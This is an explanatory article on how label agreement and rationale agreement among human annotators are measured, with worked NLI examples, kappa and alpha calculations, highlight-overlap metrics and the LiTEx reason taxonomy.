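# Label agreement and rationale agreement among human annotators

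## What are label agreement and rationale agreement?

In data annotation, people called annotators assign labels to items such as sentences, online comments or responses from an AI system, and researchers use the labels to train or test a model. Usually several annotators label the same item, and the people who build the dataset report label agreement, which is how often the labels match. Some projects also ask annotators for a rationale, which is their reason for choosing a label. Rationale agreement is the degree to which annotators give the same reasons, under a stated rule for when two reasons count as the same. Two annotators can agree on either the label or the reason without agreeing on the other.

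### One item and four annotators

Both things happen on a single item from natural language inference (NLI), a standard task in natural language processing. An annotator reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (the label "entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In this item, the premise is that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and about what would count as evidence for or against those hunches. The hypothesis is that the hunches were not realistic.

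Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected labels and reasons for this item as part of LiveNLI, a dataset of 122 items with at least ten annotators each. They avoided the technical label names and asked whether, if the first text was true, the second was most likely true, was most likely false, or could be either. Annotators could pick more than one answer, and then had to explain their choices in writing and highlight the relevant words. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, later had a trained coder sort every explanation into one of eight reason categories. Four of the annotators, here lettered A to D, answered as follows.

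| Annotator | Label | Rationale, in brief | Reason category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | The text gives no information on whether the hunches were plausible | Absence of mention |
| B | Contradiction | Someone planning to write on a topic probably knows enough to have fairly realistic opinions | Inferential knowledge |
| C | Contradiction | The author gave evidence for the hunches, so they were probably not unrealistic | Inferential knowledge |
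| D | Contradiction | The text does not state that the hunches were unrealistic | Absence of mention |

"Absence of mention" covers explanations based on something the premise leaves out, and "inferential knowledge" covers those based on background knowledge of how things usually go. B, C and D choose the same label but give two kinds of reason between them. A and D choose different labels, even though they give the same kind of reason.

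B and C fall in the same category, but a stricter rule would count their reasons as different, since B relies on what authors usually know and C relies on evidence the author supplied. (C also seems to have misread the premise, which mentions only what would count as evidence.) The amount of rationale agreement on this item therefore depends on how coarse the categories are.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets, distinguishes three forms of rationale. A highlight, or span rationale, marks the words in the item that support the label. A free-text rationale is an explanation in the annotator's own words. A structured rationale follows a set format, such as a chain of facts, fixed inference rules or answers to set questions. The form limits what an annotator can express. In one of the paper's examples, a race dog is running on a track in the premise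 and around his yard in the hypothesis. An annotator can highlight "track" and "yard", but the fact that connects them, that people do not usually have race tracks in their yards, is in neither sentence and has to be written as free text.

A study of why annotators agree or differ needs rationales written by the people who chose the labels, at the time they chose them. LiveNLI collected its explanations this way, and researchers call such explanations "ecologically valid". For e-SNLI, a much larger NLI dataset, explainers were given a fixed label to justify, so their explanations don't record why the original annotators chose it.

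### The four possible results for a pair of annotators

Any two annotators who label the same item and explain their choices can agree on the label or disagree, and can do either on the rationale. The six pairs among annotators A to D cover all four combinations.

| | Same kind of rationale | Different kinds of rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | B and C. May indicate a common reading of the item and the task, or a common mistake | B and D, C and D. May indicate compatible reasons, or different rules that coincide on this item |
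| **Different labels** | A and D. May indicate different ideas of what the labels mean, or a slip | A and B, A and C. May indicate different readings, different background knowledge or an error |

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth et al., 2026) uses the same four-way division for a slightly different comparison. Its annotators judged a hypothesis first against a caption and later against the photograph the caption describes, so each pair of judgments comes from one person. The examples still apply well enough to pairs of people.

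When both the label and the rationale match, they are the strongest evidence of a shared understanding that a single item can provide. In Riedler and colleagues' example, an annotator chose "neutral" both times because neither the caption nor the photograph established a girl's age. But two people can still share a misreading or use the same stock phrase, and a broad category can group different reasons together, as it does with B and C.

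Jiang and colleagues use the term "within-label variation" for cases where the label is the same but the reasons differ. This variation is often harmless. One of Riedler and colleagues' annotators rejected a hypothesis about a girl twice, once because she was playing and not learning a new program, and once because her parents were not in the picture. These reasons are compatible because both can be correct.

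The agreement between B and D is more worrying. If the hypothesis had instead described the hunches as realistic, B's reasoning, that authors tend to know their subject, would favour entailment. D's reasoning, taken at face value, would still give contradiction, because the premise does not state that the hunches were realistic either. Nobody asked the annotators about this variant, and D might well have answered it differently. But if the rationales describe how B and D decide, they agree here by luck, which we can't tell from their labels alone.

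A and D notice the same gap in the premise, but A thinks it leaves the question open, while D counts it against the hypothesis. They seem to disagree about the labels rather than the text. Riedler and colleagues found the same thing within one person, who chose neutral for a caption, reasoning that the people could be in Colorado, and contradiction for the photograph, reasoning that there was no evidence of Colorado. They count 14 such cases among 850 pairs of judgments and do not attribute them all to error, since people may draw the boundaries of the labels in different places. D's choice is hard to defend under LiveNLI's wording, though, because a statement that the premise leaves open "could be either". A clearer instruction might have removed this disagreement, but it would not have resolved the one between A and B.

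That last disagreement is the familiar kind, in which both label and rationale differ. A relies only on the text, while B brings in outside knowledge. B's approach was somewhat justified because the question was about what was most likely, not what strictly followed. In Riedler and colleagues' data, both label and rationale changed in 414 of the 850 pairs, neither changed in 234, and only the rationale changed in 157. These figures come only from items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted between caption and photograph, so they don't show how common each result is in general.

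### Why ordinary quality checks miss the difference

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, surveyed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. The usual ways of estimating quality are control questions with known answers, an error rate from a checked sample, and agreement between annotators. Most projects choose the final label by majority vote. All of these methods use only the labels. A majority vote among annotators A to D gives "contradiction", and a control question whose correct answer is "contradiction" would pass B, C and D, whatever rule each had followed.

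The hunches item also appears in a second NLI dataset, VariErr, where three of four annotators chose neutral and the fourth chose contradiction. This group and the LiveNLI group both split three to one, so three of the six possible pairs in each group agree on the label. The two groups therefore have the same label agreement, even though their majority labels differ. In VariErr, all three annotators who chose neutral cited absence of mention, in nearly the same words, so the pairs that share a label are exactly the pairs that share a reason category. In the LiveNLI group, only two pairs share a reason category, and one of those pairs disagrees on the label.

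Control questions can also wrongly penalise a sensible annotator. LiveNLI includes 12 items on which all five original annotators had agreed. When Jiang and colleagues gave these items to new annotators, the labels varied, and those who chose a different label often had a good reason. In one item, the premise is that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original annotators had all chosen neutral, but some of the new ones chose entailment, reasoning that museums generally draw crowds. Jiang and colleagues found that they could not filter out poor work by checking answers to control items, but the written explanations did reveal six responses in which the annotator had plainly misread the sentences.

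*Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives a reasonable argument for relying on labels. A new dataset has no answer key, so its makers cannot check whether the labels are correct, but they can check whether the process is reproducible by having several people follow the same written guidelines. If those people agree, the process is reliable, which is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. Annotators have to work independently so that their agreement comes from a shared understanding of the guidelines and not from discussing particular cases. Within-label variation casts doubt on the inference from matching labels to a shared understanding. That inference is only as strong as it is hard to reach the same label some other way, and with three labels to choose from, it is often easy.

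### Measuring label agreement: kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that some matches would occur even if both were labelling arbitrarily. Chance-corrected measures subtract these. The best known is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

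Expected agreement is the share of items on which two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. It equals the sum, over all labels, of the product of the two annotators' rates for that label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

Two cases with the same raw agreement show how much the correction matters. In the first, two annotators label 100 comments as positive or negative. Each uses both labels half the time, and they agree on 90 comments. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

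In the second case the annotators are looking for something rare, such as threats. Each marks 5 of the 100 comments as positive, and the two sets do not overlap. They disagree on those 10 comments and agree that the other 90 are negative, so raw agreement is again 90%. Expected agreement is now 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Raw agreement is high even though the annotators did not agree on any threats, because all of it comes from comments that neither marked. Artstein describes a more extreme case, in which annotators search for gene-renaming phrases in a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 qualify. Two annotators who each picked 200, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the text.

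A rare category can therefore give a low kappa despite high raw agreement, which some statisticians regard as a defect. If the two annotators had shared 3 of their 5 threats, raw agreement would be 96%, well above the first case, but kappa would be only 0.58. James (2026) calls this the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, and notes that some researchers report an alternative coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which is more stable when one label dominates. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement for someone who cares about the threats. However, with so few positives, one more shared threat would raise kappa from 0.58 to 0.79, so a small sample can provide very little information about agreement on a rare category.

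Krippendorff's alpha generalises the same idea by starting from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

If every mismatch counts equally, this has the same form as kappa. But alpha also lets the researcher set a distance between labels. With squared differences on a five-point scale, for example, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. It estimates chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label rates, so the two can differ slightly even with two annotators. Both are about 0.80 in the first case above and about −0.05 in the second.

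Computational linguists commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable. Artstein warns against relying on one overall figure. In an example from his own work, four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.786. About half the replies were deliberate evasions, and on those alone alpha was 0.097, close to chance. The annotators could tell that evasions were generally less coherent than direct answers, but they could not reliably tell one evasion from another. Splitting the data this way reveals a weakness that the overall figure hides, but it would not reveal the difference between B and D, because the input is still labels. Researchers can also apply kappa to reasons once someone has sorted them into categories, but highlights and raw free text need other measures.

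### Human label variation, perspectivism and preferences

For a long time dataset builders treated disagreement mainly as noise. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that it often reflects real ambiguity in the items, and in 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found plausible variation in at least a fifth of the NLI data they studied. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the current term, "human label variation", for differences between labels that reflect defensible readings rather than errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Perspectivism is a view about what to do with such variation. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish a weak version, which gathers many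 judgments but may still reduce them to one label, from a strong version, which keeps them all through training and evaluation. They apply perspectivism beyond matters of taste, noting that kappa was only 0.25 in one study of doctors grading ovarian cancer slides. Researchers disagree about how far to take this approach. Even keeping every label does not preserve the reasons behind them, so a fully perspectivist record of the hunches item would still group D with B and C.

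Statistical models of labelling have a similar limit. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement subject to error. In their basic model, the observed label is the item's true label plus errors from the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and passing conditions such as fatigue. An extended version allows the true label to differ from person to person. If D regularly treated missing information as contradiction, a model of this sort could detect a consistent bias towards that label, but someone would still have to read D's explanations to find the cause.

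The same questions arise in preference annotation, which AI developers use to train systems such as chatbots. Annotators see two or more responses to a prompt and choose the better one, or rate each on a scale. Developers then train the system to produce the kind of responses people preferred. The preference is a label, and it doesn't include the annotator's reason. One annotator may favour a response for its accuracy and another for its brevity or sympathetic tone. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several judgments into one. They cite an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that do allow annotators to be compared. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

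## How is agreement between rationales measured?

Two labels match when both annotators pick the same option from a fixed list. Rationales have no such list, so researchers must first decide what counts as the same reason. For highlighted words, they usually measure how much the highlighted text overlaps. For free-text rationales, they compare the wording or the meaning, sort the explanations into categories, or split them into single reasons and match these one to one. The same pair of rationales can score anywhere from 0 to well above half, depending on the method.

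### Overlap between highlights

Suppose one annotator highlights words 3 to 5 of a text and another highlights words 4 to 7. Both marked words 4 and 5, and between them they marked five words. Intersection over union (IoU) is the ratio of the two counts:

IoU = words both highlighted / words either highlighted = 2 / 5 = 0.4

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number that at least one of them highlighted. Identical highlights have an IoU of 1, and highlights with no word in common have an IoU of 0. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that mark the words supporting their answers, borrowed this measure from computer vision.

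The main alternative is token F1 (a token is roughly a word). It takes one annotator's highlight as the reference. Precision is the share of the other annotator's words that fall inside the reference, recall is the share of the reference that the other annotator also marked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With words 3 to 5 as the reference, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. If the annotators swap roles, precision and recall swap too, so F1 stays the same:

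F1 = 2 × words both highlighted / (first annotator's words + second annotator's words) = 4 / 7 ≈ 0.57

For any single pair of highlights, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it adds no information beyond IoU and only gives a higher score when the highlights partly overlap.

"F1" has other meanings in this literature. James describes a version that counts only exact matches between whole spans, which gives the pair above a score of 0. A third version, IoU F1, counts two spans as a match if their IoU passes a threshold, commonly 0.5. The pair's IoU of 0.4 is too low, but if the first annotator had also marked word 6, it would be 0.6 and the spans would count as a full match. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) list this dependence on a fixed threshold among the weaknesses of the standard measures in *Disagreeing Rationales*.

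Neither IoU nor token F1 corrects for chance agreement, which is a problem when highlights are long. If two annotators each mark eight words of a ten-word sentence, they must share at least six, so their F1 is at least 0.75 even if they chose the words at random.

### Treating every word as an item

Token-level alpha corrects for chance agreement by treating each word as an item labelled "highlighted" or "not highlighted" and computing Krippendorff's alpha as usual. For the two annotators who each highlighted eight words but had only six in common, alpha is −0.19.

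For the original pair, alpha depends on the length of the text. The annotators differ on three words (3, 6 and 7), so if the text has 20 words, observed disagreement is 3/20 = 0.15. Together they made 40 decisions, 7 of them "highlighted" and 33 "not highlighted". Expected disagreement is the chance that two decisions drawn at random from the 40 differ, which is 2 × 7 × 33 / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.296. Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.296, or about 0.49.

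The same two highlights would have an alpha of 0.37 in a ten-word text and 0.56 in a 100-word text. Each extra word that neither annotator marks counts as one more agreement, and the correction for chance removes only part of the effect. As the text grows, alpha approaches token F1. The choice of unit has a similar effect. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) computed annotators' agreement on which parts of documents were personal information, both by span and by character. It warns that the character-level scores are somewhat optimistic because they include all the unmarked characters.

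Token-level alpha also models chance agreement as if annotators marked single words at random, but real annotators highlight phrases. A better baseline would place whole phrases at random, which requires specifying how long the phrases are and how many each annotator marks. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) points out that some annotators combine adjacent pieces of information in one span where others mark them separately. It calls estimating chance agreement for such tasks an open problem.

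### Spans with uncertain boundaries

Ordinary kappa needs a fixed set of units, as *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) notes, but people who highlight freely decide how many spans there are and where each begins and ends. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, calls this unitizing. His *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (2014) gives a version of alpha that uses spans rather than words as units.

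Observed disagreement increases by one for each word that lies in only one of two overlapping spans. If one annotator marks words 3 to 5 and the other marks words 4 to 7, the disagreement is 3. If the annotators also gave the spans different categories, the shared words count as well. A span that overlaps none of the other annotator's spans adds twice its length.

Expected disagreement comes from sliding one span past the other. A three-word span and a four-word span can overlap in six positions, with 5, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 5 mismatched words, and a seventh position in which they do not overlap adds 7. The average is 25/7, or about 3.57. (For spans of lengths a and b without categories, the general formula is (a² + b²) / (a + b).) Hence

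unitizing alpha = 1 − 3 / 3.57 = 0.16

A real calculation averages over all the spans in a dataset, and a value from one pair is not very informative. In this example, the two annotators' boundaries line up only a little better than they would if spans of the same lengths were placed at random in roughly the same place. The comparison no longer depends on the length of the surrounding text.

"Unitizing alpha" refers to a family of coefficients. In Krippendorff's example, two observers mark nine units on a line and give each a value from 1 to 5. Agreement is 0.488 if the values are treated as unordered categories and 0.515 if the calculation ignores the values. A second coefficient, which also covers the gaps between units, gives 0.343. A third, which covers only stretches that both observers marked and treats the values as a scale, gives 0.744. A paper that reports unitizing alpha therefore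 has to specify which coefficient it used.

Gamma, which Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, is calculated by finding the best alignment between two annotators' spans, adding up how far the aligned spans differ in position and category, and comparing the total with what chance would produce. Unlike IoU and F1, gamma can give partial credit when spans are close but don't overlap. If one annotator highlights "not" and the other only the next word, "realistic", IoU and F1 are both 0, although the two were probably looking at the same thing. But gamma is undefined if either annotator marked nothing, so *LLMs as Span Annotators* had to exclude such examples from that calculation. This could be a serious gap for rationales, because an annotator whose reason lies outside the text may have nothing to mark.

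| Measure | Score for words 3–5 against words 4–7 |
|---|---|
| Span F1, exact matches only | 0 |
| IoU F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
| Unitizing alpha, no categories | 0.16 |
| IoU | 0.40 |
| Token-level alpha, 20-word text | 0.49 |
| Token F1 | 0.57 |

### Identical highlights, different reasons

The main weakness of highlights is that they record where an annotator looked but not what the annotator concluded, and better statistics cannot fix this. *LiTEx* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from e-SNLI in which two explanations come with the same highlighted words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One annotator explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Every measure in the table above would give this pair a perfect score. The paper also includes the reverse case, in which two people highlight different words but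 write essentially the same explanation.

Some kinds of reasons barely show up in highlights. When explainers argued that the premise did not mention something, they marked very few words in it, since there was nothing there to mark. Their highlights were also short when their reasons relied on background knowledge.

Low overlap does not prove that annotators had different reasons, either. In a small test, *LiTEx* gave two people 201 e-SNLI items with an explanation already attached and had them highlight the words that supported it. Their average IoU was 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI highlights. All of them were working from the same explanation, so an IoU of about 0.7 is compatible with full agreement on the reason. Overlap may be low partly because people stop once they have marked enough. *ERASER* observes that the human highlights in its datasets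 are generally sufficient to support a judgment but not necessarily comprehensive, so two annotators can each mark sufficient evidence without marking the same evidence.

### Comparing free-text rationales

The simplest comparison of written explanations counts shared words or short sequences of words. It needs no training or human effort, but its scores can easily mislead. In the hunches item from LiveNLI, annotator D wrote "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Annotator C argued from the author's evidence and concluded that "it is unlikely that the hunches were unrealistic". These are different reasons, but the two explanations share 6 of their 16 distinct words, an overlap of 0.38. An annotator of the same item in VariErr wrote "The judgment of the hunches is not given in the context", which is much closer to D's point. That explanation and D's share only 3 of their 15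 distinct words, an overlap of 0.2.

Some researchers also compare grammatical patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech. In Hong and colleagues' later study, *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, the overlap of single parts of speech in LiveNLI was between 85% and 89% whether or not the annotators agreed on the label. This is unsurprising, because almost any two English explanations contain nouns, verbs and articles.

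Sentence embeddings come closer to meaning. A language model converts each explanation into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

where u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. This can pick up paraphrases that share no words. Its trouble is that all explanations of one item are about the same topic, so even opposed reasons start from a fairly high similarity, and a small word such as "not" may hardly move the vector. Nor is there a natural cut-off above which two reasons are the same. On average the scores do track the kind of reasoning. *LiTEx* found that explanations of an item were less similar when they fell into more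 reason categories. An average trend of that sort is useful for comparing datasets, but it doesn't license a verdict on any particular pair.

The most direct method is to show people two rationales and ask whether they give the same reason, which is what "rationale agreement" ordinarily means. A human judge can also distinguish different but compatible reasons, such as the two for rejecting the hypothesis about the girl, from reasons that contradict each other, which a word overlap score cannot do.

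Human judges would have to compare many pairs of explanations. Ten annotators on one item make 45 pairs, so a full comparison of LiveNLI's 122 items would take about 5,500 judgments, and more than one judge should make each of them. The judges also need a rule for what counts as the same reason. Their judgments may be inconsistent across pairs, since a judge might match "it is short and clear" with both "it is short" and "it is clear" as reasons for preferring a response, but not match those two with each other. Sorting explanations into categories avoids both the pairwise comparisons and this inconsistency, because a coder reads each explanation once and any two explanations in a category count as the same.

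### The eight categories of LiTEx

LiTEx is a taxonomy of explanations for NLI. Six categories cover reasoning from the two texts alone, and the last two in the table cover reasoning from world knowledge. A coder works through a guiding question for each category. The examples are shortened explanations from e-SNLI.

| Category | What the coder looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | The two texts refer to the same person or thing | The man in the black shirt is the man in the black T-shirt |
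| Syntactic | The same meaning in a different sentence structure | "The women were walking downtown" rephrases the premise |
| Semantic | Related meanings of key words | A red plaid hat is a type of hat |
| Pragmatic | Something implied beyond the literal words | A girl who takes off her shoes becomes barefoot |
| Absence of mention | Information that the premise neither supports nor contradicts | The premise has nothing about a lake |
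| Logical structure conflict | Numbers, quantifiers or properties that exclude each other | Three is not two |
| Factual knowledge | A widely known fact | Not all houses have swimming pools |
| Inferential knowledge | Norms, customs or typical causes | A blue dress does not make a girl a flower girl at a wedding |

Once each explanation has been assigned a category, rationale agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs whose categories match. On the hunches item, the score is 2/6 (0.33) for the LiveNLI group and 3/6 (0.5) for the VariErr group.

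Sorting explanations into categories only works if coders apply them consistently. In *LiTEx*, one trained coder sorted 3,108 explanations. To test reliability, that coder and a second one both sorted a separate set of 201, agreeing on 89% with a kappa of 0.862. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, two coders reached kappas of 0.828 on 100 explanations from LiveNLI and 0.792 on 100 from VariErr. These are good results by the usual standards, especially with eight categories. But two coders still disagree on at least one explanation in ten, so some apparent differences between annotators are differences in coding.

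Reliability also varies by category. *LiTEx* gives each category an F1 score, which here measures how well the second coder's choices match the first's. The score was 0.960 for absence of mention and 0.892 for inferential knowledge, but only 0.783 for semantic and 0.714 for factual knowledge, which coders tended to confuse with inferential knowledge. No explanation in the sample involved coreference, so its reliability there is unknown. The pragmatic category scored highest, at 0.970, but on LiveNLI and VariErr the coders agreed on only 76% and 78% of pragmatic explanations. One coder of the LiveNLI sample used "semantic" for 6 explanations and the other used it for 16. These data may therefore be unreliable for estimating how common a rare category is.

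The category boundaries depend partly on phrasing. The *LiTEx* guidelines class "a man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" as a logical conflict and "tall and short are not the same" as semantic, although people with the same thought could write either. In one LiveNLI item, the premise gives a man's phone number and the hypothesis gives a different one. One annotator wrote that the two numbers did not match, and another wrote that the man's number was a different one. By any ordinary standard they gave the same reason, but the first explanation was categorized as "logical conflict" and the second as "semantic". The categories can also be too broad, as with annotators B and C on the hunches item.

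The LiTEx taxonomy is designed to sort explanations by type of inference, not by content. Two annotators in the same category reason in the same style but may have different reasons. A study that needs to know whether their reasons match has to compare the content of explanations within each category.

Each explanation also gets only one category, though it may contain several points. *LiTEx* split long explanations by hand, which raised the total from 3,006 to 3,108. For LiveNLI and VariErr, the coder chose only the most prominent category. This simplification is tolerable for one-sentence explanations of NLI labels, but much less so for preference annotation, where a person may list four or five things wrong with a chatbot's response.

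### Matching reasons one to one

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for these longer rationales to test whether an AI system that judges responses reaches its verdicts for the same reasons as human experts. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset of expert preferences with written reasons. The method has three steps and works equally well for comparing two people.

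The first step is to split each rationale into single, self-contained reasons. Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, for this and instructed it to keep specific points and merge duplicates. They kept only cases with three to seven reasons, and the average was 4.37.

In the second step, a judge scores every pairing of a reason from one list with a reason from the other on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues again used a language model as the judge. A score of 1 requires the same point with the same key conditions and evidence, 0.5 means a partial match with important parts missing, and 0 means the reason is absent, contradictory or too vague to locate the problem.

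The third step looks for the best set of matches in which no reason appears more than once. Without this restriction, a single broad complaint such as "it ignores the instructions" could match three specific ones and earn credit for all of them. Writing s(i, j) for the score between reason i in the reference list and reason j in the other list, the total is

S = the largest sum of s(i, j) that any one-to-one matching can reach

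The matching must have the highest total score, even if it leaves out the highest-scoring pair. Suppose reason X scores 1 against P and 0.75 against Q, while reason Y scores 0.75 against P and 0 against Q. Pairing X with P and Y with Q gives a total of 1. Pairing X with Q and Y with P gives 1.5.

The final score is S divided by the length of the reference list, averaged over all items:

soft recall = (1 / N) × the sum over N items of (S / number of reasons in the reference list)

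"Recall" means the share of the reference reasons that the other list recovers, and "soft" means that partial matches count.

In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a user asked for short advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters, telling people to play their game in advance. The expert list has four points: response A leaves out the product name, response A uses hashtags, response A exceeds the limit, and response B fails to mention playing in advance. A hypothetical second annotator gives three reasons. Two of them, the missing name and the excessive length, match expert points and score 1 each. The third is that A looks cluttered, which a judge might score at 0.5 against the point about hashtags. The total is 2.5, and soft recall is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

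If the second annotator's list is the reference, the same three matches give 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83. For Wang and colleagues this asymmetry is harmless, because the human list is always the standard and the AI system is always on trial. Between two human annotators neither list has that status, and a score that depends on whose list comes first is not a measure of agreement. The obvious repair has the same form as token F1:

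symmetric score = 2 × S / (reasons in first list + reasons in second list) = 5 / 7 ≈ 0.71

Even this is symmetric only if the individual scores are. Wang and colleagues' judge scores how far a reason in one list achieves the purpose of a reason in the reference list, and the score can depend on which list is the reference. "The second advertisement runs to 120 characters" fully covers "it is too long", but "it is too long" only partly covers the more specific complaint. For two human annotators, the judge should score each pair in both directions and average the results.

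To measure human agreement, the procedure would also need to list each annotator's reasons separately and keep the conflicts between them. The HelpSteer3 list in Wang and colleagues' study pools the comments of several evaluators. The splitting instructions keep only problems and discard praise, vague remarks and conflicting statements. In one case, which involved a rumour about Margaret Thatcher, an evaluator's remark that a response named the correct politician was dropped because it clashed with another evaluator's comment. Dropping conflicts makes sense for building a clean standard, but in a study of human agreement it would delete the disagreements the study is meant to find.

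Soft recall also depends on how finely the first step divides the reasons. If the splitter turned the expert's complaint about length into two points, one about the limit and one about the hashtags counting towards it, and the second annotator had mentioned only the limit, soft recall would fall from 0.625 to 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, even though neither annotator's opinion had changed. Wang and colleagues inspected 93 of the split rationales by hand and found them faithful to the originals. They also compared two language models as the judge, and the two gave almost identical scores to the systems under test (an R² of 0.983). This supports the ranking of systems, but it concerns averages, and both models could make the same mistakes about when two reasons are the same. Comparing their judgments with human judgments on a sample of individual pairs would test that.

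### Agreement on reasons when the labels match

A measure of rationale agreement over all items includes those where annotators chose different labels, and they will usually give different reasons for different labels. To find out whether annotators who agree on the label also agree on why, a researcher has to set the label disagreements aside. Hong and colleagues do this in *Agree, Disagree, Explain* with a pair of conditional kappas.

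The first, kappa(T | L), is Cohen's kappa for two annotators' reason categories, computed only on the items where their labels match. (T stands for taxonomy category and L for label.) The second, kappa(L | T), is Cohen's kappa for their labels, computed only on the items where their reason categories match. An invented example with 100 items shows how the two differ.

| | Same category | Different category | Total |
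|---|---|---|---|
| **Same label** | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| **Different label** | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The labels match on 70 items, and the categories also match on 42 of these, a raw agreement of 0.6. If the annotators' usual rates for each category would produce matches on 25% of these items by chance, kappa(T | L) is (0.6 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.47. The categories match on 50 items, and the labels also match on 42 of these, a raw agreement of 0.84. If the label agreement expected by chance is 40%, kappa(L | T) is (0.84 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.73.

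Labels match in 42 of the 50 pairs with matching categories, and categories match in 42 of the 70 pairs with matching labels. These raw figures differ only because labels match more often than categories overall, so the difference does not show that a shared reason leads to a shared label more reliably than the reverse. With three labels and eight categories, categories will normally match less often than labels, so the raw figure for labels given matching categories will normally be higher. Correcting for chance changes the size of the figures but does not necessarily remove this effect.

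Some *LiTEx* categories are defined in a way that nearly implies a label. "Absence of mention", for example, is close to the definition of "neutral". Two annotators whose explanations both fall in that category will nearly always have chosen the same label, except for annotators A and D. The *LiTEx* coder could also see the label while sorting the explanations, which may have strengthened the association between category and label. Kappa(L | T) therefore partly reflects the taxonomy. Kappa(T | L) is more useful for studying within-label variation, but it also describes a selected group of items, probably the easier ones, and the selection differs between pairs of annotators.

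### Why label alpha and rationale alpha are not comparable

Papers that collect both labels and rationales often report an alpha for each, and readers naturally compare them. Muscato and colleagues give the figures for two datasets of offensive online comments. In the English dataset, HateXplain, alpha is 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted rationales. In the Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, it is 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales. These figures do not support the conclusion that the English annotators agreed more on their reasons than on their labels, or that the Portuguese annotators did the opposite.

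Label agreement and highlight agreement are measured over different units, since a label applies to a whole comment and a highlight is a series of decisions about parts of it. The two highlights on words 3 to 5 and 4 to 7 had a token-level alpha of 0.37 in a ten-word text and 0.49 in a 20-word text. The first value is below HateXplain's label alpha and the second is above it, although the texts differ only in the number of words that nobody marked.

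The number of options also differs. HateXplain has three labels and HateBRXplain has two, while a word is either highlighted or not. LiTEx has eight categories, and free text has no limit. Each scale has its own level of chance agreement, which alpha corrects for, but this does not put different tasks on a common scale of difficulty. James makes a similar point about F1, gamma and related measures, which have no standard interpretation and depend heavily on the granularity of the task and the tolerance for partial matches. He recommends relative comparisons over absolute ones. It is much more reasonable to compare two groups of annotators by their rationale alpha on the same texts than to compare 0.49 for rationales with 0.42 for labels.

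The researcher chooses how finely to divide the reasons into categories, and this choice has the largest effect on measured agreement. On the hunches item, the LiveNLI group's score of 2/6 would fall to 1/6 if B and C were in separate categories, and would rise to 6/6 if every reason went into a single category called "gave a reason." Splitting a category can never raise raw agreement, so a researcher can produce almost any amount of disagreement about reasons by making the categories fine enough.

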